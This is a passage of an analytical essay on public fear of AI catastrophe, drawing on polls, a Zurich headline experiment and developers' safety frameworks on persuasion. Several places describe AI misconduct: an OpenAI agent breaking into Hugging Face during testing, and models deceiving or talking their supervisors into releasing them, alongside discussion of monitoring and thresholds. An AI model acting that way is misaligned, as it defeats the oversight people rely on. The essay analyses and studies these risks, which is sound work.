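The first step is the least certain. Harkness (2023) argues that chatbots write so much like people that readers attribute human qualities to them that they don't have. The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit, tested part of this claim with its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which it ran in late 2021, about seven months before the LaMDA story, and again in 2023. Pauketat (2026) reports in *2025 End of Year Summary* that Americans attributed significantly more of a mind to AI in 2023 than in 2021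 and showed more moral concern for its welfare.

Someone who feels sorry for a chatbot may be less afraid of it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, suggests that treating AI as human-like may make imagined future minds more vivid, but says researchers still need to establish whether this contributes to the fear of an AI catastrophe.

Americans who regularly use AI are more optimistic about it than Americans overall, which one might not expect if talking to chatbots frightened people. In a June 2025 survey (YouGov, 2025), 51% of those who used AI tools at least weekly thought AI would be good for society and 27% thought it would be bad, compared with 26% and 47% of all Americans. People who dislike AI tend to avoid it, which may explain much of the gap. And knowing about AI doesn't necessarily calm people. MarketingProfs reports that in a YouGov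 survey from late 2024, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36% of all respondents.

### The same question, asked again

A single poll cannot show whether fear has risen, and Our World in Data points out that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI are rare. The few questions that pollsters have repeated word for word are therefore valuable, especially those first asked before ChatGPT's release.

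The Pew Research Center asked Americans how they felt about the growing use of AI before and after ChatGPT's release. In November 2021, 37% said they were more concerned than excited. The figure was 38% in mid-December 2022, about two weeks after the release, then 52% in August 2023 and still about 50% in 2025. The release alone had changed little within two weeks, but many Americans had not yet heard of ChatGPT by then. Over the following months, they came across the chatbot and the warnings about AI together.

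British polls also show a rise. YouGov (2023) has repeatedly asked Britons to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. The share choosing robots or AI was 5% in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% about 15 months later. AI was the only cause to gain, though it remained far behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (38%) and pandemics (29%).

The share of Britons who thought human extinction was likely in their lifetime hardly changed, at around 10%, although AI had moved up the list of possible causes. Support for government contingency plans against threats from AI and robots had risen by 20 points in a year, to 64%, so people may have wanted action for reasons other than expecting extinction in their lifetime.

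YouGov has asked people in the United States how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth. The table combines those who were very concerned and somewhat concerned.

| Date of survey | Concerned |
|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| 27 to 30 June 2025 | 43% |

YouGov (2023) put the question to 20,810 adults in the first of these surveys, while most later samples were much smaller. The fall of 10 points by late 2024 is too large to be a sampling accident. The rise of 6 points in the spring of 2025 is less certain. The June survey had a margin of error of about 4 points, and if the March survey had the same, the margin for the difference between them is

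√(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 points,

so the rise is only just larger than chance could easily produce.

OpenAI released GPT-4o in the middle of this decline, which suggests that better chatbots do not automatically bring more fear. But the starting point makes the decline look larger than it was. YouGov began asking less than three weeks after GPT-4 came out and less than two weeks after the open letter, when alarm was probably near its height. Pollsters tend to introduce a question when its subject is in the news, so the first result is often unusually high.

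Rethink Priorities asked Americans how much they worried about AI's impact on their lives and on society. Worry was higher in 2024 than in 2023, even though concern about the end of humanity was falling at the time. Worry then stayed nearly level until early 2025. The overall increase was modest. A randomly chosen respondent from early 2025 had about a 59% chance of being more worried than one from April 2023, where 50% would mean no change. Even in 2025, a majority worried only a little or not at all. The researchers suggest that worry may have levelled off as people got used to chatbots, but they expect a major AI-related event could raise it again.

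In YouGov's surveys between July 2023 and June 2025, the share of American workers who were concerned that AI would take their job or reduce their hours stayed at 34% or 35%. Different fears about AI can therefore change separately after a release. People can become calmer about extinction while worrying more about society and no more than before about their own jobs.

Politics also affects who becomes afraid. According to YouGov, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals and fallen to 44% among conservatives. Both groups could use the same chatbots, so new releases alone cannot explain the difference. Liberals may have become more worried because Donald Trump, whom they distrust, was in charge of the government's response. The two groups may also have read different news.

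### Releases and incidents that did not raise fear

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the main public reactions were disappointment with the new model and grief over GPT-4o. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor report that interest in their essay of the same name surged after the release. They suppose that disappointment with GPT-5 made some readers more receptive to the view that AI will change society gradually.

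They were unhappy with this reasoning. They expect slow change even if the technology improves quickly, so a weak model doesn't support their view, nor would a sudden breakthrough count against it. They ask how reliable people's views about the future of AI can be if one product update can change them. The same objection applies to people who become frightened because one chatbot is unexpectedly good.

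A surge of interest in one essay is weak evidence about the general public, and Narayanan and Kapoor give no figures. But the case shows that a famous release can make some people less inclined to expect a dramatic future. High expectations probably mattered, since OpenAI's publicity had led people to expect a great deal of GPT-5, whereas ChatGPT surprised people who had expected very little.

Between March and September 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and warnings about rogue AI filled the news. Yet in September, 53% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, a figure the pollsters described as little changed from March. Views had already soured before these events. The March survey reported that a growing number of Americans saw more harm than good in AI's effect on their daily lives. The share of employed adults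 concerned that AI might make their job obsolete also rose, from 21% in April 2025 to 30% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

The question about daily life may be a poor measure of fear of a catastrophe. YouGov's surveys from the same month suggest instead that concern was rising. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a poll from 18 to 21 September in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports a similar trend in Britain after a week of warnings. Both pollsters could be right if people became more afraid of what AI might do to the world while their opinion of what it did for them stayed the same.

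### Why the cause is hard to establish

It is difficult to say what makes people afraid, because a chatbot's release can coincide with other alarming news, as it did in September 2026. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra early that month. On 9 September, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) said that nobody could accurately guess the odds of an AI doomsday. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) notes that Politico's pollsters polled people from 13 to 15 September, while warnings from current and former Anthropic employees were making headlines. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also called for slower development, and politicians were arguing about a proposed ban on superintelligence.

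If people were more afraid that week than in August, the cause could have been the new model, the break-in at Hugging Face, the warnings, or the political argument. These causes also influenced each other, since the experts were partly reacting to the incidents and the press was reacting to the experts. The Politico poll can't show that fear had risen, because it did not repeat an earlier survey.

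Researchers can get around this problem by randomly assigning what people see. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, did this with news headlines. They ran three preregistered experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants from the United States and Britain.

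The researchers took real headlines and opening lines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style would not affect the result. One group saw five items about AI as a threat to human existence, a second saw items about its present harms, and a third saw items about its benefits. The control group saw none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were in the next ten years, and how much they would matter.

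The headlines about catastrophe raised participants' ratings of AI's ability to cause one. On a scale from 1 to 5, the increase was 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. These increases are about 7% and 6% of the scale's length, similar to the effect of a short persuasive message in the experiments on political opinions. On a scale from 1 to 10, the increase was 0.31, or about 3%, and could have been due to chance after the researchers corrected for testing many predictions.

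Participants still rated present harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, as more likely than a catastrophe, and thought AI was more capable of causing them. They thought both kinds of harm would be about equally serious if they occurred. The catastrophe headlines had inconsistent effects on views of present harms. In the first experiment, AI's perceived ability to cause these harms increased slightly. In the second, participants rated the harms' impact lower, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in the third.

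So headlines can make a catastrophe seem more possible even when no new chatbot has come out. This partly supports the claim that press coverage raises fear, but the participants were paid volunteers who saw five headlines in one sitting, and nobody asked them again a month later. Persuasion by chatbots mostly wears off within months, and the effect of a few headlines may too, but people who read the news see new headlines every day.

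To separate the effect of a chatbot from the effect of warnings about it, researchers could vary both. They would recruit people just before a release and divide them at random into four groups. One group would get the new chatbot for a week, another would read the warnings, a third would do both, and the last would do neither. Suppose that the following share of each group then said they were concerned about a catastrophe (the figures are invented):

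| | No warnings | Warnings |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 40% | 47% |
| Chatbot | 41% | 53% |

The chatbot alone would have added 1 point and the warnings alone 7. If the two had independent effects, the group with both would have reached 40 + 1 + 7 = 48%. The other 5 points would come from the combination, perhaps because people take a warning more seriously after a machine has talked to them like a person. If the chatbot had instead made people calmer about the warnings, the figure would have been below 48%.

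It would be difficult to keep the groups separate, since nobody can stop volunteers from reading the news or opening a free chatbot at home. Researchers could instead compare countries where a company releases the same chatbot months apart. If people in both countries read the same warnings, a larger rise in fear in the first country would suggest that using the chatbot contributes to it. Pollsters would need to ask the same question every week, starting well before the launch, or they would miss when opinion changed.

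### Do companies stoke the fear to sell their products?

AI companies take part in several of these steps, because they release the chatbots and their leaders are among the experts who give warnings. Some critics think that the warnings are advertising. *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, which Weiss-Blatt published in Techdirt in April 2023, collects frightening remarks by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, including his statement that a bad outcome would mean "lights out for all of us". She also quotes the journalist Brian Merchant, who argues that a company selling fearsome power has no reason to worry about scaring its customers. People who believe that a machine is powerful enough to end the world will readily believe that it can do commercial work, such as running a call centre.

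Others suspect a political motive. Harkness thinks companies expected regulation in 2023 and wanted to look responsible so they could help write the rules. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies argues that companies and commentators use the public's taste for apocalypse to get attention, and that each warning encourages more. He lists earlier warnings that proved false, including 1960s predictions of worldwide famine. But his list leaves out warnings that proved right, so it can't show how often such warnings are false.

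Baum finds it plausible that developers encourage the fear to make their products seem more advanced. But he points out that corporations have long tended to play down the risks of their products to avoid regulation and damage to their reputation.

AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* starts from the same pattern and draws the opposite conclusion. Even the nuclear industry always minimised the danger of its reactors, so AlgorithmWatch considers it a radically new trick for AI executives to exaggerate the danger of AI. It adds that executives who joined the call for a moratorium in March 2023 did not stop their own work.

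The comparison with nuclear power is weaker than either side suggests. A reactor that could explode produces no more electricity than a safe one, so the danger doesn't help the seller. With AI, the abilities that make a system dangerous often make it valuable too. A model that can find flaws in any computer system could be a terrible weapon, but it could also help companies repair their software. So an AI company has more to gain from talk of danger than an energy company does, and Baum's pattern may not hold.

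The moratorium is also ambiguous evidence. An executive who signed and carried on may never have meant it, or may have wanted everyone to stop but kept going because rivals would have taken the lead if only one company stopped.

The heads of most large technology companies have played down the risk of extinction, while the warnings have come mainly from specialised developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2023, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called the rhetoric of doom "dangerous and unethical". If fear were good for sales, most AI companies would probably spread it, so this split fits the idea that some company leaders are sincerely worried. It could also mean that fear is more useful to firms whose main product is a powerful model than to firms that earn their money from advertising or online shopping.

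The fear is also older than the companies. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the concerns go back decades. He accepted that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product, but rejected the idea that the risk was a publicity stunt. As early as 2016, when OpenAI had no chatbot to sell, Altman talked about an AI that attacks people. Some of the most extreme warnings come from people like Yudkowsky, who wants to shut the industry down. Weiss-Blatt replies that such people have interests of their own, because fear brings donations to their organisations. That may be a reason to check their claims carefully, but it isn't evidence that they are helping OpenAI.

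Investment in AI and talk of extinction both grew in 2023, but that doesn't prove that the talk brought in the money. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT increased interest and investment, and that the faster development that followed led to more concern.

If the warnings were meant to win over the public, they have not worked well. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in AI company leaders, and 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. But investors and business customers may be a more important audience, and they may react differently.

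Both motives may be at work, sometimes in the same person. A better test would compare companies' public statements with what they do when their business could suffer. The charge of marketing would be much stronger if executives spoke of extinction to investors while their lobbyists told lawmakers that the risk was too remote to regulate, and weaker if they supported binding limits that hurt their own sales. Even proof of a marketing campaign would not show that the danger is unreal, because a warning can serve the speaker's interests and still be correct.

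## Is it too early to act on the fear?

A warning can be sincere and correct but still come too early to justify a particular response. People who say it is too early to act may think that nobody can do anything useful yet, that a clearer sign will come while there is still time to act, or that the drawbacks of the precautions outweigh their benefits. These are all claims about whether acting now is worthwhile, so the answer can be different for a research grant and for a worldwide ban on new models.

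### The case for not waiting

People could not undo a takeover, and defences against one may take years to build. OpenAI's recent history supports the second point. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the abilities that the company considers most dangerous. When OpenAI published it in April 2025, the company said it expected to update the document before any of its models reached the highest level, "Critical". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in mid-August 2026 that the rewrite was under way. But when OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the "Critical" level on 1 September, sixteen months after publishing the framework, its announcement, *Path to Astra*, still linked to the old version.

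Many people accept that preparation takes time but would still rather wait until the danger is closer. Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) argues that no sign will ever settle whether that time has come. It starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke began to fill a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Students responded 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors pretending not to care.

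Yudkowsky thinks people who see smoke hold back because they are afraid of looking foolish, not because they doubt there is a fire. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but when it sounds, everyone learns at once that it is acceptable to leave. He expects no such alarm for AI, only warning signs that people can always explain away. For example, when a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, part of what people learned was that chess was easier for machines than they had thought.

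Experts may not see a breakthrough coming. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one. Yudkowsky also describes a conference panel on which prominent AI researchers agreed that human-level AI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, only two panelists answered, both hesitantly.

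These examples all come from inventions that did arrive, and Yudkowsky concedes that people had also said flight was decades away when it really was. The examples show that an expert's confidence is weak evidence that a breakthrough is distant, but they don't show that one is near. One reader of the essay objected that there is no fire alarm for an alien invasion either. Yudkowsky borrows a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which astronomers see a spaceship that will land in thirty years, and people start preparing immediately. But everyone in that story knows the aliens are coming, and AI sceptics dispute that we have such knowledge about AI.

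One of his predictions has held up well. He wrote that some leading scientists would believe advanced AI was close only once it seemed intelligent in conversation. ChatGPT seemed intelligent to many people, and the disagreement continued.

His claim that there will never be an alarm now looks too strong, because a company can decide in advance which sign it will act on. After the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also expanded its monitoring, which adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. People who disagree about the future can still agree on such a threshold. But OpenAI's threshold does not bind other companies, and OpenAI can change it.

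### What a false alarm costs

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage of text fluently for several paragraphs, but released only a small version. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

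Some critics accused the company of seeking publicity, and the delay made it harder for outside researchers to study the model. The delay also kept the technology out of reach only briefly. In August 2019, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own version of the full model, built with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

Delaying GPT-2's release did little direct harm, since few people needed the model urgently. OpenAI could also release it later, but could not have taken it back once others had copied it. The damage to trust may have been greater, because people who remember a warning about a model that now looks feeble have a reason to discount the next warning.

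The warning about GPT-2 was a false alarm for that model, but for language models in general it was arguably only early. Seven years later, models out-argue champion debaters. Even so, a law passed in 2019 to deal with GPT-2 would probably have focused on fake news articles and spam, not on long conversations with a chatbot.

Narayanan and Kapoor observe in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not happened, while AI companions and the harm done by sycophantic models had surprised most observers. Kokotajlo's 2021 forecasts were remarkably accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its effects on society, as he has acknowledged. People who act early may therefore prepare for the wrong danger, even if they correctly predict what the technology will be able to do.

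### When is a precaution worth its price?

Suppose, with invented figures, that a precaution costs $10 billion, that an AI catastrophe would do $100 trillion of damage, and that the precaution would prevent one in ten such catastrophes. It is worth its price if

probability of catastrophe × 0.1 × $100 trillion > $10 billion,

which means that the probability must be above 1 in 1,000. At a probability of 1%, the expected benefit is $100 billion, ten times the cost. At 1 in 100,000, it is $100 million, a hundredth of the cost.

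Real forecasts fall on both sides of this line. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate for extinction through AI was 3% among the experts and 0.4% among the superforecasters. Suppose the precaution works only against persuasion, and persuasion would be decisive in a tenth of these cases. The relevant probabilities are then 0.3% and 0.04%, so the experts should take the precaution and the superforecasters should not. No experiment can show which group is right about an event that has never happened, and the one-tenth figure is also a guess.

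Waiting also has some value, because a later warning could show whether the precaution is necessary. Suppose the probability is again 1%, and there is a 95% chance of a clear warning early enough for the precaution to work. By waiting, people give up 5% of the expected benefit, or $5 billion, but will probably save the whole $10 billion, so waiting is the better choice. If the chance of a timely warning is only 50%, they give up $50 billion, and it is better to act now. Yudkowsky in effect puts this chance close to zero, while someone who trusts thresholds like OpenAI's will put it higher.

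The method fails if someone treats extinction as an infinite loss, because any precaution would then be justified, whatever the sacrifice and however unlikely the danger. A precaution can also create new dangers. If a measure lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points but raises the chance of an equally terrible war by 0.2 points, it is a bad idea even if it costs nothing. This is one reason Baum wants to see warning signs before governments take drastic measures.

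The International AI Safety Report 2026, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the problem of when to act an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, society may be unprepared. The report's findings on manipulation illustrate the dilemma. In experiments, AI-written text can change beliefs as effectively as text written by people. People have also used AI to manipulate others outside experiments, but the practice is not yet widespread.

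### Do warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Fear of a catastrophe may also distract people from present harms. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and three colleagues made this objection in 2023, in reply to the open letter that called for a pause in AI training. They argued that the letter drew attention to imaginary future minds and away from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking data and flooding the world with synthetic media.

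Baum agrees that such harms matter, and mentions biased text, environmental damage and the low-paid workers who help keep harmful content out of models' answers. He replies that they are no reason to ignore takeover altogether, but critics can accept this and still complain that takeover gets too much attention. His better reply is that studying the danger can help settle how much attention it deserves. If researchers look closely and find the risk low, the case for concentrating on other problems becomes stronger. He also suggests that the public, experts and policymakers may be biased against taking catastrophic risks seriously, in which case such risks would tend to get too little attention.

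In the Zurich experiments, headlines about catastrophe did not consistently reduce people's concern about present harms. But those experiments measured readers' opinions, and the objection is at least as much about legislators and regulators, who have limited time and staff. To test the objection, researchers would need to examine budgets and bills to see whether work on one kind of harm has displaced work on the other.

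The conflict also depends on the measure. If developers stopped rewarding flattery in training, they would help lonely users now and might make it harder for a later model to win over its supervisors. Isolating models more strictly during tests, however, would not help the workers who label violent text.

### Building resilience instead of restricting models

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to pay attention to AI and society to become resilient, which means able to adapt to harms that nobody foresaw. AI as Normal Technology argues that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, and that this gives companies, institutions and governments many opportunities to intervene. It also argues that the most important limits on AI lie outside the models, so a model could not remove them by improving its own design. Narayanan and Kapoor even think it may not be particularly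 hard to control AI systems without first giving them the right aims.

The original essay also argues against government limits on who may build powerful models, because a few companies would then control them and a failure at one of those companies would affect everyone.

Resilience is an especially attractive defence against persuasion, because propagandists could still use small models if the largest ones were restricted. For example, a company could require two people to approve access to its most sensitive systems, which would also help against human swindlers.

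The break-in at Hugging Face is evidence against part of this argument, because the model responsible did its damage during testing, before OpenAI had released it. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that an agent with a route to the internet is already deployed, whatever its developer calls it. Much of OpenAI's response also fits their advice, because the company strengthened the barriers around its models and its monitoring of them. But it also paused training, which suggests it did not think limits outside the model were enough.

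Persuasion poses a particular problem for resilience. To adapt to harm, a society has to notice it and agree on its cause, and misleading models could make people worse at both. Resilience also assumes that people get another chance after a failure, which they would not have after a takeover.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they may eventually have to revise their framework, and that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. That is a good reason to combine resilience with some restrictions, or at least to watch for signs that it is failing. They are planning an early warning system that would identify when AI agents have crossed important thresholds of ability.

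### What developers and regulators decided about persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework listed persuasion as one of four dangers to track, along with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and autonomous models. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list on 15 April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the update as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most.

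OpenAI explained that persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It added that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, such as laws on labelling AI-generated content. It said it would continue to prohibit the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and to investigate covert influence operations. The company tracks an ability only if the risk meets all five criteria in the table. It did not publish its judgement on each criterion for persuasion, so the judgements in the last column are not the company's.

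| Criterion | What it requires | Does persuasion meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from the ability to severe harm | Yes, though every known path has doubtful steps |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Doubtful; experiments measure opinions and small actions |
| Severe | A plausible way to cause harm on the scale OpenAI defines | Only in the more extreme scenarios |
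| Net new | An outcome nobody could achieve with the tools of 2021 | Partly; propaganda is old, but private conversations with millions of people are new |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once or cannot repair | Usually not, but yes if someone helps a dangerous model to escape |

OpenAI's decision is therefore defensible for ordinary political persuasion, which is mostly gradual and which voters can resist. It is less defensible if a society is slowly losing its ability to judge danger, because nobody knows when the damage would become irreversible.

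The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI had not even made persuasion a "research category", its label for abilities that need more study before the company can track them. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

The objection is right about mass persuasion, but OpenAI still studies some of the persuasion that a takeover would need. One of its research categories, long-range autonomy, includes the ability to trick people when a plan requires it. Another covers models that undermine their safeguards, for instance by deceiving people.

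By contrast, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Developers sign the code voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those who sign its safety chapter agree to assess all four risks in their most capable models, but they set their own criteria for acceptable risk.

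The effect on OpenAI was limited. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, partly to meet the requirements of the code, and the framework again lists harmful manipulation as a risk. For cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, OpenAI describes three tiers of increasing danger and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It does neither for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory" and considers monitoring after release more suitable than testing beforehand.

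That makes sense for influence campaigns, since conversations that look innocent one at a time may form a suspicious pattern across a thousand accounts. But if a model talked its own supervisors into releasing it, monitoring after release would come too late. OpenAI also can't monitor models that people run on their own computers.

OpenAI (2026) says its older Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The revision it announced in August 2026 concerns monitoring, alignment and security, and the announcement does not mention persuasion. OpenAI still addresses persuasion mostly through the Model Spec, its public guidelines for how its models should behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the version of 29 October 2026 includes human agency among its five core values, so models should help users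 make their own decisions. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully follow this version.

Google DeepMind did the opposite of OpenAI. In September 2025, it added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation to its safety framework (Google DeepMind, 2025). A model that reaches such a level could create a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes extra precautions. A model reaches the manipulation level if people could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts", according to the definition quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

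Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, still includes the level. It is listed under misuse, so it covers people who use a model to manipulate others. The part on misalignment, which deals with models that have the wrong aims, covers stealth and situational awareness but has no separate level for persuasion. The framework might therefore not cover a model that manipulates its supervisors for its own ends.

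Google DeepMind does test for manipulation with human participants. Google DeepMind (2026) describes an experiment with three groups: one gets material that doesn't come from AI, one talks with a model, and one talks with a model explicitly instructed to manipulate people. The researchers measure how well manipulation works and how often the model attempts it. The company had already included manipulation as one of four risk areas in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). But it, too, calls the threshold exploratory, and it is hard to say what result in a low-stakes study would indicate a danger of severe harm.

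One way around this difficulty is to set two thresholds. Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses "yellow lines" for early warnings and "red lines" for intolerable danger, and applies them to seven areas, including persuasion and manipulation. Most of the models the laboratory tested had crossed the yellow line for persuasion, but none had crossed a red line. A developer can take less demanding measures when a model crosses a yellow line and keep the more demanding ones for a red line.

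### Public support for slowing down

Most Americans do not think it is too early to act. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 30% of respondents wanted American AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. Of all respondents, 91% considered it very or somewhat important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI.

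Such large majorities make action politically easier, but they do not show which action would work. The question about pace also left out the downsides of a delay, such as later medical advances or a smaller lead over China. People who chose "slow down" may have wanted anything from a two-week pause like OpenAI's to a delay of several years.
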